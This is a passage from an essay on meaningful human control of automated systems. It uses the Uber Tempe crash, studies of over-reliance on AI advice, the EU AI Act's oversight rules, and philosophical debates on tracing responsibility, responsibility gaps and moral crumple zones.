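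Her failure to watch the road was therefore mostly a failure of motivation. But unlike the dam operator who wanted to get home for a match, she may still have cared whether pedestrians lived. She may have trusted the car so much that it didn't occur to her that anyone was in danger. That would be a mistake about the facts, although her training had covered the system's limitations.

By the time she looked up, one second before the impact, she could no longer prevent the crash. This was a failure of capacity, but it resulted from what she had chosen to do earlier, much as Betty may have failed to mow the lawn because she set her alarm too late.

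Suppose instead that Vasquez had left her phone at home and tried hard to watch the road, but her mind had wandered after half an hour in which nothing happened. Herzberg might still have died, and better motivation would not have saved her, because nobody can concentrate perfectly on an uneventful road for a whole shift, however much they care about the people on it.

### What Uber removed and neglected

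Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop about what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. It believed a new tablet had made the note-taking easy enough for one person. But a second person can also spot a hazard the driver has missed, and drivers are less likely to watch television in front of a colleague. Removing the second person therefore removed a protection both against drivers who were unable to respond to a hazard and against those who were unwilling to watch for one.

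Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The standard braking system, which works whether or not the person in the driver's seat is paying attention, avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

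Uber banned operators from using phones at the wheel and had cameras pointing at them, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They had good reason to look, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

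Uber's managers could easily have had the recordings checked, so the problem was not a lack of capacity. It is less clear whether they didn't care or didn't see the need. The investigators concluded that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and it had no dedicated safety manager. This seems closer to the active responsibility gap of the IT manager who didn't think limiting harm was her job than to the commander's disregard for civilians.

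After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, alert the operator, and send a report to a supervisor. The alert helps an operator whose mind has wandered, and the report gives a careless operator a reason to pay attention.

The NTSB does not assign blame. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) contains no findings about what she was doing or could have done, so it doesn't help separate what she was unable to do from what she neglected to do.

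### Do overseers catch a machine's mistakes?

Researchers have also tested whether people correct a computer's errors. In 2019 Green and Chen gave participants case files like those a court uses to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Some files included a computer's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make the participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. The participants relied too heavily on the score, so they repeated the model's pattern of decisions instead of correcting it. The book also mentions research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

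*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent test of over-reliance. It used 122 questions that a combined system passed to people because the AI had low confidence on them. The AI answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly. The table shows how one kind of AI assistance changed people's accuracy, compared with no assistance.

| The AI's answer | Change in people's accuracy | p-value |
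|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | +17.4 percentage points | 0.006 |
| Wrong (76 questions) | +5.3 percentage points | 0.213 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the assistance made no difference. The gain was therefore clear when the AI was right, but could easily have been due to chance when it was wrong. Another kind of assistance, which dealt with parts of the task, produced no significant gain even when the AI was right.

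*Toward Human-AI Complementarity* interprets the contrast as a sign of over-reliance. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did no worse with its help than without it, whereas serious over-reliance should have made them do worse. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the difference between the two gains, about 12 points, could be due to chance.

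The experiment also differs from Vasquez's situation because the AI was wrong on most of the questions. Someone who oversees a system that fails once in 50,000 trips has much less reason to be suspicious. The participants also knew they had a question to answer, whereas a safety driver first has to notice that something is wrong.

Time pressure can make it impossible to check a warning. Suppose an overseer needs five seconds to find out whether a warning is genuine but has only three seconds to act on it. She can trust the machine or ignore it, but she can't judge whether it is right. She lacks meaningful control over that decision, however well trained or motivated she is. An overseer who has ten minutes and uses only ten seconds is in a different position, even if she makes the same mistake, because she had time to check properly.

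To find out whether people miss errors because they can't find them or because they don't try, researchers can change the reward and keep the task the same. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which participants recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research volunteers, had to work out when an AI assistant was wrong. The researchers planned to have another AI imitate the participants' methods on new questions. Only one of the two groups knew that each participant would receive £6 if imitating their methods raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

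If people catch more errors when they expect a bonus, they could have caught some of the errors they miss without one. But as with the vouchers in addiction treatment, this would not show that they would respond the same way to a moral reason.

### Feeling less responsible

A machine's recommendation may also weaken people's sense that a decision is theirs. For example, an official who decides whether families receive a housing benefit might once have read each file and written the rejection letters herself, knowing that she was the one turning people away. If a computer now recommends each decision and she clicks to confirm it, she has as much causal control as before, because no family is refused unless she clicks. But she may feel that she is only passing on the computer's decision.

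Someone who supervises an automated system might feel less responsible for the outcome for several reasons. She hasn't weighed the case herself, so the reasons for the decision don't seem to be hers. If she overrides the computer and is wrong, the mistake will look like her own, but if she agrees with it, she can say she followed the recommendation. She also knows that programmers and managers contributed to the result.

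In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023) warn that when many people interact with an AI system, responsibility may become so diffuse that "no one feels morally engaged". They offer no measurements, but the drone crash experiment in *Don't blame me* provides some evidence, because participants who had no meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The official is allowed to reject the computer's recommendation, so the finding applies to her only if she has no meaningful choice in practice. That might be the case if she has only a few seconds for each file, or if her manager reprimands her whenever she disagrees with the computer.

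Feeling less responsible does not by itself make anyone less able to act. The official can still read the file, so she keeps meaningful control and may be to blame for a careless rejection, but she may be less motivated to read it. If she sincerely believes that the computer makes the decisions, she has a different problem, because she lacks the understanding of her own responsibility that the tracing condition requires. Her employer could correct that belief by explaining her role. Having her write down her own view before she sees the recommendation might help restore her feeling of responsibility.

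### What the EU requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, includes rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or admit to a university. Article 14 is mainly about design. Companies that provide such a system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
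- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override it, or stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU planned to apply them from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time, which made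 compliance harder than legislators had expected.

Cars are largely exempt from the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by a particular list of EU laws, and that Articles 14 and 26 are not among those provisions. The list includes the laws on approving motor vehicles, so neither article would protect pedestrians from a European version of the Tempe car.

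Where the articles do apply, they cover most of what an overseer needs for meaningful control. Authority and the means to stop a system provide causal control, while competence and training provide knowledge and skill. Knowing about over-reliance helps overseers guard against it. But neither article requires an overseer to care about preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues' racist admissions overseer could have every quality on the list. He doesn't rely too much on the system. His conduct would break laws against discrimination, but he could still have the necessary competence, training and authority.

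Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively. A provider could meet this requirement and then sell the system to a university that puts the racist in charge of it. This is true even if "effectively" implies good intentions, as one could argue from Sterz and colleagues' view that an overseer with bad intentions is not effective.

The omission has a practical reason. An inspector can look at a training certificate but can't easily find out whether someone cares about applicants. It is easier to require arrangements that make motivation less important, such as spot checks or a second overseer. Article 26's requirement of "support" might include these. Vasquez had training and full authority to take over, but she had nobody to keep her attention on the road.

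Others have tried to influence overseers' attitudes directly. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) points out that oversight researchers have studied technical and organisational skills much more than moral deliberation. It reports three pilot studies of exercises in which people engage personally with critical questions, listen to one another and balance conflicting views. Such exercises might help someone who has never thought about whom a system could hurt, but they seem less likely to help someone who has thought about it and doesn't mind, because he could take part very competently without changing his attitude.

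### Matching authority to ability

Putting a person in charge of a machine can be unfair to that person, as well as dangerous for others, if nobody checks what the person can really do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule for this from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and others. People should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

$$\text{responsibility} \leq \text{authority} \leq \text{ability}$$

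Here, authority means what someone is permitted and enabled to control. Ability includes skill, judgement, and resources such as time and tools. A driver who may take over at any moment has authority, but if the car warns her only at the last second, she lacks the ability to use it. The quantities have no common unit, so the formula can help people remember the rule but can't be used for calculations.

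When a job demands too much of people, its designer can increase their ability or reduce what depends on them. In Tempe, Uber made its drivers responsible for noticing every hazard on a long, dull drive, which people cannot reliably do. It could have made them more able to do this with shorter shifts and a second operator, or depended on them less by leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on.

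Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues combine this rule with three other requirements. Designers should state the situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it can. The machine's representation of the situation should be compatible with people's understanding of it, so that a driver doesn't believe the car is in control while the car's software treats her as in control. Finally, what the machine does should be traceable to decisions by people who knew they were responsible. One of their examples is a car that pulls over after detecting an accident and reminds its driver of the duty to help any victims.

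The rule about ability works less well when a supervisor is unwilling, rather than unable, to exercise control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that a manager who merely signs off on an AI's hiring recommendations may lose the ability to exercise his authority. This is true if he has forgotten how to assess candidates, or if the AI gives him nothing to assess. But if he could read the applications and chooses not to, he already has the ability, and giving him more will not help the candidates. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that meaningful human control does not stop people from knowingly using a system unethically.

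Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposes a broader framework intended for any kind of autonomous system. It covers the machine, its user, and the people who design the machine, train the user and make the regulations. A designer needs to consider all of them because a system, like the commander's weapon, might serve its user perfectly and still fail to respond to the reasons of everyone further away. Calvert also recommends redundancy, meaning backups that work if one part of the system fails, and notes that the theory of meaningful human control had not previously included it. The Tempe crash is a strong argument for including it, since Uber had removed one backup after another until only Vasquez was left.

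The framework is less convincing about the effects of experience, because people who use a reliable machine also learn that they can stop watching it. Calvert writes that users gain knowledge of a system through experience and so become better able to control it, which is often true. But Vasquez, who knew the route very well after 73 trips, may have been a worse overseer than she was on her first.

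These proposals have had little practical testing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate theirs with two imagined cases, an automated car and an AI system for hiring. Calvert built his framework from existing literature and shows how it might apply to medical diagnosis, but he leaves adopters to validate it with doctors, patients and regulators.

Suryana and colleagues came closer to a test in 2025, when they applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the results. The method revealed gaps between what drivers expected of their cars and what the cars did, as well as inconsistent adherence to required procedures. It can locate failures of control, but it doesn't measure how much control there is. Interviews also can't establish that a car designed according to these principles would hit fewer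 people. That would require comparing designs, for example by measuring how often safety drivers miss a hazard with and without a colleague in the next seat.

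## Who is responsible when the controller falls short

A driver who is too drunk to brake in time lacks meaningful control of his car, but few people would accept this as an excuse. Philosophers explain why by "tracing" responsibility for the outcome back to something that happened earlier, when someone still had the control that responsibility requires. That person may be the driver himself or someone else who left him unable to act well.

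### The drunk driver

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe a man who gets drunk at a party and drives home. Drink has slowed his reflexes so much that he can't avoid running over a pedestrian. But he could have stayed sober, and he knew, or should have known, that getting drunk might lead him to drive home and hurt someone. Fischer and Tognazzini conclude that he is responsible for running over the pedestrian.

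Tracing therefore requires that, at some earlier time, the person had control over what they did and could foresee the result. In *More Trouble with Tracing*, Shabo (2014) mentions a motorist who decides to drive while a new medication is impairing his judgement. If he didn't know about this side effect, he isn't to blame for the decision. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone secretly drugs a driver's tea. That person, not the driver, is responsible for the crash.

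Tracing would not make JoJo, the dictator's son, responsible for his cruelty if he has never been able to understand why cruelty is wrong, because there would be no earlier time when he had the necessary control.

Some philosophers would blame Dan only for what he did while sober. As Shabo reports, Andrew Khoury denies that people are to blame for the consequences of their actions. In Khoury's view, consequences matter only as evidence of a person's attitude. Luck therefore doesn't affect blame, and a drunk driver who gets home safely may be as much to blame as one who kills a pedestrian. But Shabo points out that we also blame people for decisions they make while drunk, such as Dan's decision to drive, and he thinks Khoury's proposal does not cover these.

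Agule (2016) rejects tracing because he thinks it gives the wrong result for "unlucky Odysseus agents". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast before the Sirens' song could impair his judgement. Suppose Dan similarly gives a friend his car keys before his first drink, but the friend absent-mindedly hands them back at midnight and Dan drives. It would be harsh to blame Dan as much as a man who took no precautions. A defender of tracing could agree, since Dan had good reason to expect he wouldn't drive.

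### Becoming someone who cannot do better

Tracing is harder to apply when people lose the ability to act well gradually. A dam operator might worry about the campers so much that he can't sleep, so he teaches himself not to think about them. After 20 years, he can no longer see their safety as a reason to act. He caused this himself, but he had no idea that it would happen.

Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many apparently good cases for tracing have this problem. One of his examples is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude and insensitive when he lays off long-serving employees. Vargas supposes that Jeff's character leaves him without the control that responsibility requires. At 15, Jeff noticed that the boys who were popular with girls were jerks, so he decided to imitate them, and in less than a year he had become one. We want to blame Jeff for how he treated the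 employees, but at 15 he couldn't have foreseen that he would ever lay anyone off. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine our idea of what a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has really lost control, since we normally assume that even a confirmed jerk could behave better. But even if he has, they think tracing works, because there are several ways to describe what he needed to foresee:

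- that he would fire these particular employees, on this day and in this manner;
- that he would fire some employees, somewhere, in a despicable manner;
- that he would treat some people badly because he had become a jerk.

A 15-year-old boy could not have foreseen the firings, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough to make him responsible for the firings. Similarly, a man who chooses to get drunk can be responsible for what he does afterwards without knowing whether he will hit a cyclist or a bus shelter.

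Vargas anticipated this reply and suggested changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly. Their answer is reasonable if he could see that he was upsetting his classmates, but less so if he noticed only their admiration. Timpe (2011) also defends tracing in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, arguing that it is much less problematic once we look more closely at what people must know to be responsible.

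A person can also be responsible for harm without foreseeing that it *will* happen. In another of Vargas's examples, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini trace his responsibility back to the throw, because he could have foreseen that he *might* drop her.

This helps with the dam operator who freezes when he sees a family in the water's path. If he has panicked at the lever before and told nobody, he could have foreseen that it might happen again. If he has never panicked before, he is more like Vargas's Paulina, who freezes as an alligator approaches her two-year-old son. Fischer and Tognazzini think that if fear literally paralysed her, she is not responsible for failing to save him.

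Shabo thinks this strategy may work for Jeff, but only because Jeff decided to become a certain sort of person. Shabo's own character, Greg, never makes such a decision. At a new school, Greg copies the sneers of the popular children without thinking. He later stops sneering, but by then he has a deep tendency to divide people into big shots and nobodies. As an adult, he cannot treat the interests of people he looks down on as reasons. When his company asks him which jobs to cut, he recommends even more cuts than his superiors expected, hoping for a slightly larger bonus.

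Shabo goes through 12 points in Greg's life, from the first copied expression to his first job, and finds none at which Greg should have seen that he risked becoming indifferent to serious hardship. Shabo still thinks Greg is to blame. He tentatively suggests that foreseeability matters in cases like drunk driving but not when someone's free choices gradually form their character.

The compromise has a serious drawback, because it blames Greg for something he could neither help nor foresee. It may be better to accept that he is less responsible for the job cuts than he appears to be. We could still blame him for the snide remarks he made at school, since he knew the other children didn't like them. We could also blame his superiors, who gave him the task because they expected him to recommend deep cuts.

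### The duty to check a system beforehand

Tracing usually concerns one person's earlier and later actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to groups of people who use complex machines, drawing on van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots.

Modern airliners have a collision-avoidance system that steers them away from other aircraft that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system, but he can override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own. Suppose a pilot needs to override the system and discovers in mid-air that he can't. He is "locked in", and it is too late to do what he ought to do. But if a check before take-off would have revealed the problem and he didn't do one, he may be responsible for the collision, much as Dan is responsible for running over the pedestrian.

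Van den Hoven calls this duty to check a "meta-task responsibility", because it is a duty to make sure one will be able to carry out one's other duties. The pilot may ask someone else to do the inspection. He also has to rely on engineers, mechanics, inspectors and office staff, since nobody could examine a whole airliner before every flight. If he has done all he reasonably could and the system still prevents him from acting well, one of them may be responsible.

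Designers have a corresponding duty not to make such checks impossible or unreasonably difficult. For example, new software at the dam might ignore the lever for the first ten minutes of a scheduled release. If the designers explained this clearly in the manual, an operator who never opened it has no good excuse for failing to stop the water. But the designers are at fault if they didn't mention it and the operator could discover it only by flooding the campsite.

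### The programmers and the commanders

Sometimes each person involved has only part of what responsibility requires. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of an autonomous weapon, the programmers know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate what the weapon can do.

Suppose a commander doesn't know that the weapon can't tell a rifle from a rake. She sends it into a valley at harvest time, and it kills several farmers. Her ignorance seems to excuse her, and the programmers didn't order the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in such a case there is "arguably a responsibility gap", because no single person satisfies the tracing condition.

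Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. As they define it, a gap exists when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that such a gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone.

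The argument depends on their definition of a gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, instead defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we strongly feel someone should bear. Such a mismatch is coherent. The farmers' families may be certain that someone must answer for the deaths even though nobody meets any theory's conditions for responsibility, in which case either the families or the theories are wrong.

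Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people think they see responsibility gaps. People assume somebody must be to blame for any terrible event, though some are accidents, and they imagine a human in the machine's place. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, wrote that a human who did what an autonomous weapon did would immediately face a charge of war crimes. But if the weapon can't respond to moral reasons, a young child is a better comparison, and we don't see a responsibility gap when nobody blames a toddler.

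People may also overlook indirect blame, which falls on those who set things up so that someone else, or a machine, would do harm. A person who sabotages a car may be to blame for the crash even though someone else was driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a factory where safety officers and managers fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The safety officers and managers have no excuse, but the people running the factory that day do, because the safety measures weren't their job.

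Who is indirectly to blame for the farmers' deaths depends on why the commander overestimated the weapon. If the programmers knew about the rakes and left them out of the manual, they are to blame. If the manual contained a clear warning that the commander didn't bother to read, she failed in her duty to check. If officials cancelled her training to save money, despite the programmers' warnings, they are to blame. If more than one of these things happened, several people share the blame.

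Not feeling responsible doesn't excuse the programmers. A babysitter who thinks that watching the child is somebody else's job may still be to blame if the child falls into the pool. The tracing condition seems to allow for this, since it requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them. The programmers could probably have understood this if they had thought about it. On that reading, they satisfy the condition, and the example is not a responsibility gap even by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's standard.

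The example is still a failure of control because, before the attack, nobody who knew about the defect saw it as their job to keep the weapon out of the valley. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this a control gap, and it exists whether or not an inquiry later finds someone to blame.

Indirect blame may also fall short of what a disaster seems to call for. Da Silva quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit about a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might seem an appropriate penalty. Pettit would hold companies themselves responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accept this, since they mostly assume that organisations are moral agents.

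Pettit also worries that if companies could not be responsible, people might use them to escape blame. A manager might deliberately keep the people who know a product's dangers away from those who decide how to use it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that anyone who sets out to exploit such a loophole is indirectly to blame for the result. This is convincing when someone planned the separation, but if it developed as the company grew, blame depends on whether anyone should have noticed it, which may be unclear.

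### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't supply more water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

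The operators had no direct display of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the focus on them drew attention away from other people who had shaped the situation. The control room's designers had not given the operators the information they needed. Managers had known about trouble with the pipe for weeks but chose not to shut down the reactor, and they had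 told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

The operators had causal control over the pumps, which they switched off on purpose. But like the dam operator whose levers had the wrong labels, they didn't know what they were really doing. Tracing corrects the mistake of blaming them alone, because it involves finding out why they didn't know.

Elish also mentions the crash in Tempe, but Rafaela Vasquez fits the description less well. She had full authority to take over the car and could have watched the road. Uber's managers were also at fault and had removed the second operator. This does not by itself excuse her, but anyone who blames her should take it into account.

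A company could create a moral crumple zone while appearing to satisfy the tracing condition. It might train one employee to understand a system, which the condition requires, and have her sign a statement accepting responsibility for what it does, but give her no power to change it or switch it off. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority would forbid this. If the system then hurt someone, the managers who devised the arrangement would be more to blame than the employee.

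### Compensation without blame

Victims often need money long before anyone knows who was to blame. Under strict liability, they can receive it without proving fault. Suppose the law makes the water company pay for any damage caused by water from its dam. A family whose tent and car are swept away will receive the same payment whether the operator panicked, didn't care, or pulled a lever with the wrong label. The court doesn't need to find out which of these happened, so the payment doesn't settle whether anyone was to blame.

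Da Silva discusses several proposals to use legal liability where moral responsibility is missing. Christian List suggests that if an AI system can't be responsible, the law could require someone to accept strict liability for the harm it does, as a second-best solution. Others recommend holding people with partial control over an outcome vicariously liable, which means liable for what another party does. Da Silva points out that if the person who pays is not morally responsible, the responsibility gap remains. Someone who did nothing wrong may also have to pay.

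This can still be fair, because the water company profits from the dam and can insure against floods more easily than campers can. These reasons justify making the company pay, but not resenting its staff or imprisoning one of them.

Some victims also want an apology, which is harder to arrange by law. Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something she had no part in. He cites a dilemma from Maximilian Kiener about leaders who accept responsibility for a disaster. Either they were to blame all along, so there was no responsibility gap to fill, or they weren't, and they can't become blameworthy by saying that they are. Kiener suggests that someone may still take responsibility afterwards and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. The campers might then have someone to talk to, although taking responsibility would not make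 that person guilty.

Compensation can even make it harder to find out who was to blame. If the company pays quickly and the campers drop the matter, perhaps nobody will ask whether a supervisor knew that the operator had panicked before. The operator could then be alone at the lever again the next evening.
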